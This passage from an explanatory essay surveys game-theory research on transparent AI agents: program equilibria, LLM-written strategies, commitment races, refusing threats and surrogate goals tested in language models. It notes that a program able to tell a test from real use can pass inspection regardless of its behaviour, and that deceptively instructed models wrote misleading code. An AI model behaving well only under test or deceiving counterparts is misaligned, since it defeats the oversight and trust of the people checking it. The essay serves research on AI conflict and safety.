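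When caution was 0.8 and hints were based on how similarly programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed less transparency. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the hints were based on similarity of code instead of behaviour. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

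This sharpness comes partly from the design. Each program switches its move when its belief passes a fixed level, so a small change in the hints can change many moves at once. The existence of a threshold is less surprising, since Gauthier's constrained maximizers also needed to recognise one another reliably enough. Under the opposite assumption about proof length, populations still cooperated at high transparency but no longer had a single threshold.

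The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always substitute a program that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent. The opponent may know a good deal about the program, but nothing that reveals which move it will make. They proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither side randomises are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

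Their example is black-box testing, in which an inspector sees only a program's responses to test inputs. A program that can tell a test from the real interaction can behave well in the test regardless of what it does in the interaction. In Chicken, the same theorem leaves the two outcomes in which one side drives on and the other swerves, so concealment rules out mutual restraint but does not determine which side gives way.

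### Programs that language models write

Researchers wrote all of these programs by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs instead. They gave Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, one of three aims: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to do so using deception where that helped. Each agent in a pair wrote its program ten times, and saw its opponent's previous program before each rewrite. The programs could also read each other's code while playing.

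One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, which is played on a grid where coins of two colours appear. A player gains a point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses two points when the other player takes one of those coins, so players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner averaged the payoffs for each pairing and applied the replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff-maximisers eliminated both the cooperative and the deceptive agents, whatever the starting mixture. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative type and the deceptive type were each stable once common, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. They suggest the results differed because tit for tat is easy to write and hard to exploit, while the Coin Game has no equally simple way to reward good behaviour and punish bad.

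The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they wrote misleading code more than occasionally, but they did not earn much more than the agents they faced. The payoff-maximisers that won the Coin Game weren't especially ruthless. Their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade exploitation, and they switched between exploiting and defending as the situation changed. This suggests that a rule against exploiting others can lower an agent's payoff when cooperators have no good way to retaliate. It doesn't show that selection favours agents committed to extortion, since the experiment didn't include any.

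The agents also made less use of transparency than the theory assumes. Their programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first of the ten versions, and later versions relied more on the history of play. Models also read code imperfectly. In a separate test, they read the code of 239 strategies and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

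In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had language models write code in response to an opponent's code. They tested only coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where threats would have had little purpose.

### When only one side can read

Reading may also be one-way, as when a customer can examine a company's AI system but the system learns nothing about the customer. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn its move in advance.

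In Kovařík and colleagues' main example, Alice must decide whether to entrust $100,000 to an AI system that could either earn a $50,000 profit, split equally between her and its maker, or steal everything. Without simulation, she keeps her money. If she can simulate the system for $7,000, then in one equilibrium she does so five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while the maker programs it to steal only 7 per cent of the time. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and the maker $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues proved that cheap simulation can make both sides better off whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated.

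In other games, the ability to look is a handicap. In the following game, the reader's payoff comes first:

| | Visible player goes left | Visible player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Reader goes up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Reader goes down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither player can see the other's choice, the visible player goes left, which is better for it whatever the reader does, so the reader goes down and gets 2. But if the reader is sure to look first, the visible player can go right. The reader's best reply is then up, which gives it 1 and the visible player 2. Going right works like a threat, because the reader then gets nothing by going down. The reader would be better off if it were known to be unable to look.

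This result and the original one are both possible when reading is free, but the original disappears when someone pays the reader to look. Kovařík and colleagues found the same effect in Chicken and in a game of threats. Subsidised reading removes the equilibrium the reader prefers and leaves the one the visible player prefers, so an agent that others are certain to inspect can be ruthless at their expense. The reader does not always lose, because the subsidy also removes the equilibrium in which both sides gamble, the worst of the three for both.

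In one example from this analysis, simulation made both sides worse off because of the risk of theft, not because of threats. Two business partners would each earn 100, but one can simulate the other's choice of password and steal the proceeds. The other foresees this and declines the partnership. The analysis leaves out threats by the reader because it assumes a reader always makes its best reply to whatever it sees. An agent that could both read others and commit to punishing them might do much better.

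### What the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out

A program loses nothing by refusing to cooperate with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is also its best reply. In Chicken, the best reply to a driver who won't swerve is to swerve, so standing up to an aggressor leaves a program worse off than giving in.

Transparent learning agents behave very differently in the two games. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) paired agents that could predict each other's moves and adjusted their behaviour after every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that only followed their own immediate gains learned to defect despite predicting each other. Agents that also anticipated how the opponent would learn came to cooperate. The most successful version averaged 29.8 when paired with itself, close to the 30 that mutual cooperation paid each agent in both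 games.

In Chicken, the same version averaged only about 21 against itself. An agent with a different learning rule, which looked further ahead than its opponent, moved towards driving straight whatever the opponent did, so the opponent learned to swerve. Nobody had taught it this tactic, which is the equivalent of throwing out the steering wheel. Agents using a cruder calculation of the opponent's learning often both drove straight, each wrongly expecting the other to swerve. Hutter concluded that transparency and foresight make the Prisoner's Dilemma easy but leave Chicken hard, because each agent tries to push the other towards the outcome it prefers.

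Barasz and colleagues noticed that programs like FairBot can turn almost any game into a bargaining problem but offer no way to solve it.

None of these papers puts readable programs under selection in Chicken, but a small example made up for the purpose gives an idea of what could happen. Two drivers who swerve get 3 each. If only one dares to drive on, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both dare, they get 0. There are four programs:

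- Dare always drives on.
- Reader swerves for any program that will dare, and takes advantage only of programs that would swerve regardless. Two Readers both swerve, by the same kind of assumption that let Ellingsen's responsive types split evenly.
- Clan swerves for exact copies of itself and dares against everyone else, like CliqueBot.
- Fair dares only against programs that would dare against it. (It has to be written like FairBot, to swerve on proof that the other will swerve. Written like CupodBot, it would crash into its own kind.)

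Each row shows what a program earns against the others:

| | Against Dare | Against Reader | Against Clan | Against Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reader | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Clan | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Fair | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In a population of Dares and Readers where a proportion *x* are Dares, Dares average 5(1 − *x*) and Readers average *x* + 3(1 − *x*). These averages are equal when *x* is 2/3. At that point each type earns 5/3, or about 1.67, and four meetings in nine end in a crash. Reading lets Readers avoid crashing with Dares, but it also lets Dares exploit them.

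A few Clan programs now arrive. Each gets 0 from the Dares and 5 from the Readers, for an average of 5/3, the same as Dares and Readers. But Clan programs earn 3 from each other, while Dares earn 0 from them and Readers earn 1. Clan therefore spreads and eventually replaces both. Making crashes worse would not stop it, because Clan treats outsiders exactly as Dare does and differs only in cooperating with its own kind. The tagged coercers that cooperated among themselves had a similar advantage.

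Fair can't spread in the same mixture. It gets 0 from the Dares and 3 from the Readers, for an average of only 1. Any newcomer that won't yield to Dares gets nothing in two thirds of its meetings, so it has to get 5 from every Reader just to keep up. DupocBot didn't have this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it lost nothing by defecting against a defector.

Yet Fair is hard to displace once it is common. Fair programs earn 3 from each other, while a Dare or Clan program that enters gets 0 from each of them. If only Clan and Fair are present, each earns 3 from its own kind and 0 from the other, so whichever starts with more than half the population takes over. The same is true of two Clans with different code.

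Like Ellingsen's fair types, a Fair population is vulnerable to the type that gives way, in this case Readers. Readers also earn 3 there, and they do better than Fair programs whenever a few Dares appear. Once Readers make up more than 60 per cent of the population, a newly arrived Dare or Clan program earns more than 3, and daring can spread again.

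## Do visible commitments start a race to commit first?

A driver in Chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver still has one. The Dare programs did this because someone wrote them that way. But when agents choose their own commitments, each has a reason to commit before the other does.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that such a race could end in disaster. His argument concerns agents that judge options only by their expected consequences, not by how those options came about. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to anyone already committed to hurting them if they refuse, unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

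Suppose two inspectable agents are about to bargain. Each can expect the other to give in to any commitment it learns about, and knows that it would do the same. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. Waiting would give it time to think, but it might then find that the other has already committed. So it commits earlier than it otherwise would, when it knows less. If both do this, they may lock themselves into commitments that can't both be met.

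The temptation to commit first is large with the first Chicken payoffs used earlier (1 for winning, −1 for giving way, 0 if both swerve and −10 each for a crash). Let *p* be your estimate of the chance that the other driver is binding himself right now, too late for either of you to react. Binding yourself is worth 1 − 11*p* on average, and waiting, then swerving whatever happens, is worth −*p*. Binding is therefore better whenever *p* is below 10 per cent. Two drivers who each put the risk at 5 per cent will both bind themselves, expecting an average payoff of 0.45, and they will crash.

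Kokotajlo argued that the pressure to commit is strongest early on, when agents may not yet be intelligent enough to see this coming. He was replying to the objection that intelligent agents would foresee the problem. He gave the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but who fortunately had no way to bind herself to it. He didn't think disaster was the most likely outcome, and he described his claims as weakly held.

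### Who counts as first?

Which agent commits first depends on what each knows about the other's commitment when it makes its own, not on clock time. If one agent binds itself in March and another does so in June without having heard about it, neither was first in this sense, and they can clash just as if they had committed at the same time. An agent can also be first before it exists. If you predict that a rival's next AI system will insist on 9 out of 10, and you plan around that, you have already given way to it.

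The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Because neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they find out.

An agent can also learn about a commitment by predicting what the other agent will do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992) that if two drivers both rely on such predictions to reason as if they were moving first, they will crash head-on. According to Gibbard, a driver may reasonably think "if I am going to drive straight on, he expects me to" if both drivers know what a rational driver would do. But to justify driving on, the driver needs a different claim, "if I were to drive straight on, he would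 expect me to", which he can't simply assume.

A driver can assume this if the other really will inspect them before choosing. But the two drivers can't both be in this position. Gibbard imagined two robots that can read each other's programs and can't act at random. They play a Ghanaian clapping game in which one tries to jump on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. If each could predict the other in time, they would both match and not match, which is impossible. So at least one robot must fail to predict the other in time, even though both are fully transparent.

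In the clapping game, each robot wants to be the one that predicts, but in Chicken, the driver who predicts that the other will go straight gives way. Each driver would therefore like to be easy to predict and to avoid being influenced by its own predictions about the other.

### Would AI systems race harder than people?

Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect devastating threats, and ruinous battles over them, to be a worse problem with AI systems than with people, among whom they are uncommon. A person can't simply decide to be bound for life to take revenge, but an AI system might do so by altering its code. It might also convince others more easily that it had done so. Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than any person.

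Kokotajlo also expected reputation to restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. People often refuse to give in to a small threat because giving in would invite more. An AI system might face a threat so severe that inviting more no longer matters, or it might not believe that there are other powerful agents who would exploit its weakness. Finally, people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them, and he wanted AI systems to do better than that.

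A system that can rewrite its own code to become inflexible may also be able to reverse the change, and others will take this into account. Its commitment holds only if the change also removes the system's ability to undo it.

Clashes are less serious when agents can abandon their commitments by accepting a penalty. Dutta (2024) built on Schelling's work to model such bargainers in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*. They either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands and later accept the penalty for conceding. Clashes in this model cause delay and waste, but the bargainers eventually settle. Kokotajlo's worst cases require commitments that nobody can abandon, or that are worse for the agent to abandon than to carry out.

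### When two ideas of fairness clash

Kokotajlo's most striking example involves two AI systems that aren't motivated by greed. After thinking about game theory for a while, each alters itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who tries to bully it. But they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to demands for more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to demands for more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

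Both solutions are standard ways to define a fair bargain. Suppose two parties can share up to 10 units, but the second can use no more than 5 of them, and both get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution is the division with the largest product of the two gains. Here each party gets 5, because 5 × 5 = 25 is larger than 6 × 4 = 24 or 7 × 3 = 21.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could possibly get. The first party could get at most 10 and the second at most 5, so the first must receive twice as much. This gives them about 6.67 and 3.33, or two thirds of each party's maximum.

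Each party can defend the answer that suits it. The second can argue that its limit of 5 is irrelevant, since an even split would have given it 5 anyway. The first can reply that an even split gives the second party everything it could use, but gives the first only half of what it could use.

If each party refuses anything worse than its preferred solution, they need 6.67 + 5 = 11.67 units, but only 10 are available. Both get nothing, just as they would if each greedily insisted on 9. Yet they were only 1.67 apart, and if either had accepted the other's idea of fairness, the first party would have received 5 or the second 3.33.

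Punishment can make fair-minded agents do even more damage than greedy ones. If each party also gives up 1 to make the other, whom it takes for a bully, lose 5, both end up with −6. A greedy party with no wish to punish would have ended up with 0.

One remedy is to refuse unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose the second party thinks the first deserves 5, but the first demands 6.67. If the second accepts with a probability just under 75 per cent, the first averages just under 5, so it gains nothing by demanding more, and they still usually reach a deal. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argued that such policies solve only part of the problem. They deter unfair demands from a bargainer who considers them before choosing a demand, but the other bargainer may have committed without checking the policy, to avoid being influenced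 by it.

DiGiovanni also considered a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written about decision theory. Each party first proposes the outcome it considers fair. If they disagree, each offers fallback outcomes, each worse than the last for itself and slightly worse for the other party. In the example, the first party never offers the second more than 3.33, and the second never offers the first more than 5, so they could agree on just below 5 and 3.33. This wastes more than 1.67 units but is far better than getting nothing. Neither party can gain by exaggerating what it considers fair, because the other's standard limits what it receives.

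An agent that expects its opponent to back down may prefer to go without a safety net, for fear that it would make the opponent bolder. The opponent could promise not to demand more than it would have without the net, but it would then have to prove how it would have behaved in a situation that never arose.

### Can conditions or delays stop the race?

An agent can make its commitment conditional, binding itself to do one thing if the other party does its share and something else if it doesn't. In *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, Oechssler (2026) studied such commitments in a broad class of games where people contribute to a common benefit. He showed that when players meet repeatedly and adjust their commitments without opening themselves to exploitation, they reach contributions where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

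That is encouraging for cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma. DiGiovanni distinguishes these collective action problems from bargaining problems, in which the parties want different agreements. A conditional promise doesn't settle a bargain, because "I will accept a fair share if you do" leaves open what a fair share is.

A conditional commitment can prevent a clash over a pie of 10, but only by giving something up. Suppose an agent commits to demand 7, but to accept 3 if the other is already bound to demand 7. This agent never clashes with someone who always demands 7, but it rewards greed, as Ellingsen's responsive types did. Without the exception, it may again end up with nothing.

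A mandatory delay is another possible remedy. Suppose drivers can bind themselves only through a shared registry, which might be a blockchain or an international body. Each commitment remains provisional for one minute. Before the minute is up, the driver submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals it afterwards. A driver may make this decision depend on the other driver's only if the other registered first. The decisions are sealed because drivers who could reveal them early would race to do so.

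In a version of Chicken where the winner gets 10, a driver who swerves loses 20 and each driver loses 100 in a crash, the protocol could work as follows. Alice registers a commitment to drive on. One second later, Bob does the same before seeing hers. Without the delay, they would crash and each lose 100. With it, Bob can submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers, and Alice can keep her commitment. She then gets 10 and he loses 20.

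They can also use the minute to find a deal that is better for both. Bob might offer to stop, admit publicly that Alice won, and pay her 1 if she stops too. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. This works only if an extra rule lets Alice make her decision depend on Bob's later offer.

The delay gives the agents time to notice a clash, but it doesn't remove the advantage of being early. In the simple version, Alice's one-second lead is worth 30 to her, the difference between her payoffs for winning and swerving. Bob can also drive on, hoping that Alice will back down. And the protocol works only if agents make their commitments through the registry, whereas a naturally obstinate bargainer has no registered commitment to withdraw.

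### Can an agent get the benefits of commitment without hurrying?

Some decision theorists hope that updateless agents could avoid the race. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received some information, even if another action now looks better. For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she gives you $1,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid after heads. Once you see heads, paying gains you nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth $450 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays after heads, without having made a formal commitment.

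This suggests that an agent could take its time. When it meets an opponent, it could work out what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to, and do that. DiGiovanni accepted that, if others can verify this way of deciding, it could prevent some foolish commitments, such as those an agent makes because it never thought of another reasonable solution. But two updateless bargainers would each refuse to let their demands depend on the other's, to avoid losing bargaining power. They would be playing Chicken as if they had to choose simultaneously, and each would drive on if its original beliefs made the other seem likely enough to swerve.

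Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, made a similar case. Letting your action depend on what you learn helps you avoid a crash, but it also lets others influence you by choosing what there is to learn. An updateless agent decides in advance which information may affect which actions. It bases that decision on its original beliefs, which may differ from other agents' beliefs.

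Yudkowsky objected to the idea that such agents would be afraid to learn. He argued that an updateless agent can learn anything safely because it responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said he had a different problem in mind. An agent may know that its opponent is driving straight on and still follow an earlier policy of not swerving, so two agents with such policies can collide even if both know what the other will do.

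Kokotajlo had a more personal reason for caution. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he was later glad that he had been unable to make that resolution binding.

### Would a superintelligence find this easy?

Yudkowsky expected sufficiently intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto replied that greater intelligence helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays the same. A stronger Go program is more likely to beat a human, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing the copy, because each agent becomes better at reaching agreements and also better at getting a little more for itself. We therefore can't assume that stronger agents would clash less often just because they are better at everything else, though this argument doesn't show that they would clash more.

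The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a related concern in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. An AI system might become powerful without being good at avoiding failed bargains. Even extremely capable systems might start from different beliefs and make incompatible demands.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence, took the opposite view. It considered distant agents that learn about each other only by running simulations. Each agent can think for as long as it likes before simulating the other, so it doesn't need to commit hastily. It should choose a demand carefully and bind itself to it before running the simulation. Because both agents know that the other is doing this, they should choose roughly compatible demands.

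If the demands overlap slightly, each side destroys only part of the other's share. Suppose both demand 51 per cent of a pie. Each allows the other 49 per cent, and takes away a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. The shares settle at 47 per cent each. In general, if both demand *D* per cent and *D* is at least 50, each ends up with 200 − 3*D*, until nothing is left:

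| Each side demands | Each side ends up with |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 65% | 5% |

The extra punishment discourages bargainers from demanding too much. Without it, a bargainer could demand 70 per cent in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30, and still get 49 per cent if it met someone who asked for 51.

Under this rule, small mistakes cause small losses, but larger ones still cause large losses. In the dispute between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, where the parties demand 50 and 66.7 per cent of the 10 units, the first party gets 3.33 units and the second gets 1.67. They lose half of the total, although both wanted only what they considered fair.

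The essay's author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. Suppose you make a commitment but will still yield to anyone who became completely inflexible before learning that you would make this exception. The exception can't encourage anyone who knows about it to become inflexible, so it seems harmless to you, and it saves you from some clashes. But if many agents make the exception, an agent that commits without knowing about it wins, so the original incentive to commit early may return. The author still thought the rule could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster, but that is a much weaker claim than the one in the essay's title.

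### Racing and being selected

A race among agents that choose their commitments differs from selection among agents with fixed dispositions, even when the payoffs are the same. In a population playing the version of Chicken where a crash costs 10, the share of drivers who always go straight settles at 10 per cent, because crashes bring it back down if it rises higher. The same figure applies to a driver deciding whether to bind himself, who should do so only if the chance that the other driver will go straight is below 10 per cent. But he has to estimate that chance. Two drivers who both put it at 5 per cent can both be wrong, and nothing corrects them before they crash.

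Fixed types don't need to race, because they don't commit at any particular moment. Racing is a problem for flexible agents that would benefit from becoming inflexible before others do.

Selection can also settle disputes about fairness that reasoning leaves open. Suppose a population contains some agents that follow the Nash solution and others that follow the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet at random to divide the 10 units described earlier, each is equally likely to be the party that can use only 5, and any unclaimed units go to waste. On average, the agent in each row earns:

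| | Against a Nash agent | Against a Kalai-Smorodinsky agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nash agent | 5 | 2.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky agent | 1.67 | 5 |

Nash agents spread unless more than 4/7 of the population (about 57 per cent) follow the other standard. Either standard can therefore become universal, after which there are no more clashes. Kokotajlo's two AI systems had no shared history in which to settle on one standard. Two populations that had settled on different standards would have the same problem when they met.

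Selection can also act on a tendency to commit hastily. Soto thought that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they hold on to early beliefs and clash more often. Agents that always adapt, on the other hand, can be exploited by others. However, a single disastrous clash between very powerful agents might leave no later generation in which more cautious agents could do better.

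### Does looking first slow the race?

A commitment wins concessions only if the other agent can see it, so there is no race to commit without some inspection. But if each agent could instantly see whether the other had committed, neither would commit without knowing that the other already had, and the slower one could give way.

The dangerous cases lie in between, and faster inspection doesn't always make them safer. Suppose two agents will each commit at a random time in the next 100 days, and each needs 10 days to verify what the other has done. They clash if they commit within 10 days of each other, which happens 19 per cent of the time. If verification takes one day, the risk falls to about 2 per cent. But if both agents hurry because they can be seen sooner, and commit at random times in the first 10 days, the risk returns to 19 per cent.

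Whether visible commitments start a race also depends on what others can inspect. A public record of completed commitments lets an agent check for a clash before it binds itself. But if others can see an agent's unfinished reasoning, and can tell that it is undecided and likely to give way, they can bind themselves while it is still thinking. Kokotajlo was especially worried about agents whose thoughts others can observe, because they can't bluff and are under constant pressure to stop thinking and commit. An agent that could keep its deliberations private and publish only the result would have less to lose by taking its time.

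## Can a visible refusal to give in make threats pointless?

An agent can keep its deliberations private and still publish their result, for instance that it will never give in to a threat. In the running example, a threatener demands 4 of a target's 10 and would lose 1 if it carried out its threat to do 8 of damage. A target that visibly refuses to give in keeps its 10, because a threatener has nothing to gain from it, while a target that visibly would give in ends up with 6. Selection would then replace targets that give in with targets that refuse, until threateners gained nothing from extortion.

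The best reply to the worry that inspection rewards ruthlessness is that inspection makes a refusal to give in as credible as a threat. An agent that refuses to give in need not threaten or exploit anyone, so it can be kind in every other respect. But the defence works only against threateners that can see the refusal and respond to it, and the agent must be able to tell a threat from a hard bargain.

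### When threateners cannot pick out the refusers

Suppose a share *s* of targets refuse and the threatener can't tell them from the rest. It then averages 4 − 5*s*, like a threatener that is extortionate by nature, so it gains from threatening when *s* is below 0.8. In general, if the threatener demands *g* and loses *c* by carrying out the threat, the threshold is *g*/(*g* + *c*). Threats are therefore harder to deter when *c* is small. If *c* were only 0.1, about 98 per cent of targets would have to refuse.

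Reaching 80 per cent is difficult because refusing doesn't protect the individual refuser. Below the threshold, threateners threaten everyone, so a refuser ends up with 2 and a payer with 6. Selection then makes refusers rarer, although all the targets would be better off if more of them refused. Above the threshold, nobody makes threats and both types keep 10, so payers can become more common by chance until threats resume.

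Threateners who can recognise refusers leave them alone and threaten only the payers. A single refuser in a population of payers then keeps 10 while each payer keeps 6, so refusal can spread even if refusers are very rare at first.

Partial visibility can make refusing the better policy, but it can also revive extortion. Suppose threateners recognise a refuser with probability *v* and threaten everyone else. A refuser averages 10*v* + 2(1 − *v*), or 2 + 8*v*, which is more than a payer's 6 if *v* is above one half. Now suppose 90 per cent of targets refuse. A threatener that can't recognise any refusers would lose an average of 0.5 per threat, so it makes none, and the payers are safe too. A threatener that recognises 80 per cent of the refusers can skip 72 of every 100 targets and threaten the other 28, including all 10 payers. It gains 40 from the payers and loses 18 on the 18 refusers,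 so the threats are worth making.

### Threateners that threaten anyway

Some threateners don't respond to refusal, like the one that, in a momentary lapse, killed Parfit's threat-ignorer. Suppose a proportion *f* of threateners are fixed, meaning they threaten everyone they meet, while the rest read their targets and threaten only payers. A visible refuser then averages 10 − 8*f* and a payer always gets 6, so refusing is better only if *f* is below one half.

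Refusing is better than paying only if *f* is below the demand divided by the damage, here 4/8. If the threatener could do damage of 40 instead of 8, refusing would be worse whenever more than a tenth of threateners were fixed. A few fixed threateners capable of great harm can therefore make refusal a losing disposition.

But fixed threateners do worse than threateners that read their targets, because only the fixed ones lose 1 for each refuser they threaten. Selection therefore reduces the share of fixed threateners as long as there are refusers, and the outcome depends on whether the fixed threateners or the refusers disappear first.

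Suppose targets and threateners are separate populations that evolve at the same speed under continuous replicator dynamics. If 60 per cent of threateners are fixed and half of targets refuse, the fixed share falls below one half while many targets still refuse, and refusal takes over. If 90 per cent of threateners are fixed and only 10 per cent of targets refuse, the refusers die out by the time the fixed share has fallen to about 89.7 per cent, after which being fixed no longer puts a threatener at a disadvantage.

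Threateners might also attack refusers to discourage others from refusing. Tobias Baumann, who proposed a different defence, raised this problem in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. He explained that any commitment that makes threateners worse off gives them a reason to punish agents for adopting it, but he allowed that refusal might still prove valuable.

In a large population, punishing a refuser would mostly benefit other threateners. The attacker loses 1, but if the attack frightens another target into giving in, the 4 goes to whichever threatener meets that target next. A single powerful threatener that keeps dealing with the same targets would have much more to gain from attacking one refuser to frighten the others.

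### Threat or hard bargain?

An agent that refused every demand that came with an unpleasant alternative would miss many good deals. One test, based on Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings, is whether the other party would do the same thing if it knew in advance that you would never give in. The threatener in the example would not, since it would lose 1 and gain nothing. A supplier who says he will sell to your rival unless you meet his price would probably still sell to the rival.

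The test requires knowing the other party's motives and alternatives, and Baumann thought it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) gave language models examples of threats that it can be sensible to give in to. One was a kidnapper's ransom demand, and another was an employee's threat to take inside knowledge to a competitor unless given a reasonable raise. If the firm refuses on principle, the employee might well leave anyway, and the firm would lose a good worker.

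Such mistakes can easily lose an agent more than refusal saves it. Suppose a visible refuser meets nine honest partners for every threatener, and each honest deal is worth 5 to it. Refusing the threatener saves it 4. If it mistakes a proportion *m* of honest demands for threats, it loses 45*m* across the nine partners. When *m* is above about 9 per cent, it would have done better by giving in to threats.

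An agent can also define extortion in its own favour. If it treats any demand for more than 3 out of 10 as extortion, it is a stubborn bargainer that insists on 7. Even without greed, two agents with slightly different standards of fairness can each mistake the other for an extortionist.

### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

Baumann's defence reduces the harm from threats that refusal fails to deter. The agent adopts a surrogate goal, one it did not originally care about, so that others will threaten that goal instead of its original ones. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld first proposed this defence in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published an account the next year.

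In Baumann's example, Alice receives death threats from Bob, who wants her money. She changes her values so that she also cares intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. Bob can now threaten to make such a sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives.

In the running example, the target could come to care as much about the threatener burning 1 of its own money as about losing 8 itself. Both threats cost the threatener 1 to carry out. Suppose the target gives in to either threat three times out of four. Measured by the target's original goals, the results are:

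| | Ordinary threat: target, threatener | Surrogate threat: target, threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | 2, −1 | 10, −1 |
| Average | 5, 2.75 | 7, 2.75 |

The target gains 2 on average, but the threatener earns the same as before and so has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than the original one. If burning 0.9 is then as persuasive as the ordinary threat, the threatener averages 2.775 and will switch. This inducement makes extortion slightly more profitable.

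Alternatively, the agent could give in less often to ordinary threats. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this could backfire if a threatener fails to notice the surrogate goal, because the agent would then respond differently to threats that can really hurt it.

Alice must choose the goal carefully. Platinum spheres of that size almost never occur, so caring about them won't distract her from the rest of her life. A goal such as preventing murder would be useless, since Bob could threaten it and Alice's life with the same act. Bob must also believe that she has changed. She should announce the change before she makes it, because once she cares about spheres she will want to hide that she does.

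The two threats must also remain about equally attractive to the threatener. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as an obstacle, since each side usually doesn't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. If burning money costs the threatener more than the target supposes, the threatener will go back to the ordinary threat.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

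Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money exactly as they would an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much money as the rumours would have cost the restaurant. A third version contained a pointless threat, which the models were supposed to ignore.

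The models needed detailed instructions before the test could begin. In early trials, some seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones.

The team then compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt explaining the surrogate goal. The second was fine-tuning, or training GPT-3.5 further on examples of the desired responses. In the third, the model checked whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and responded to the rewritten version. It took each step in a separate context, so the context for the response contained no sign that the original threat was harmless. The fourth method used the same three steps with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

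The team sampled 20 responses to each scenario and compared how often the model gave in to each kind of threat. They also tested side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat:

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change in behaviour when nobody made a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | A little over 5%, or more than 10% if the model could not reason in writing first |
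| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

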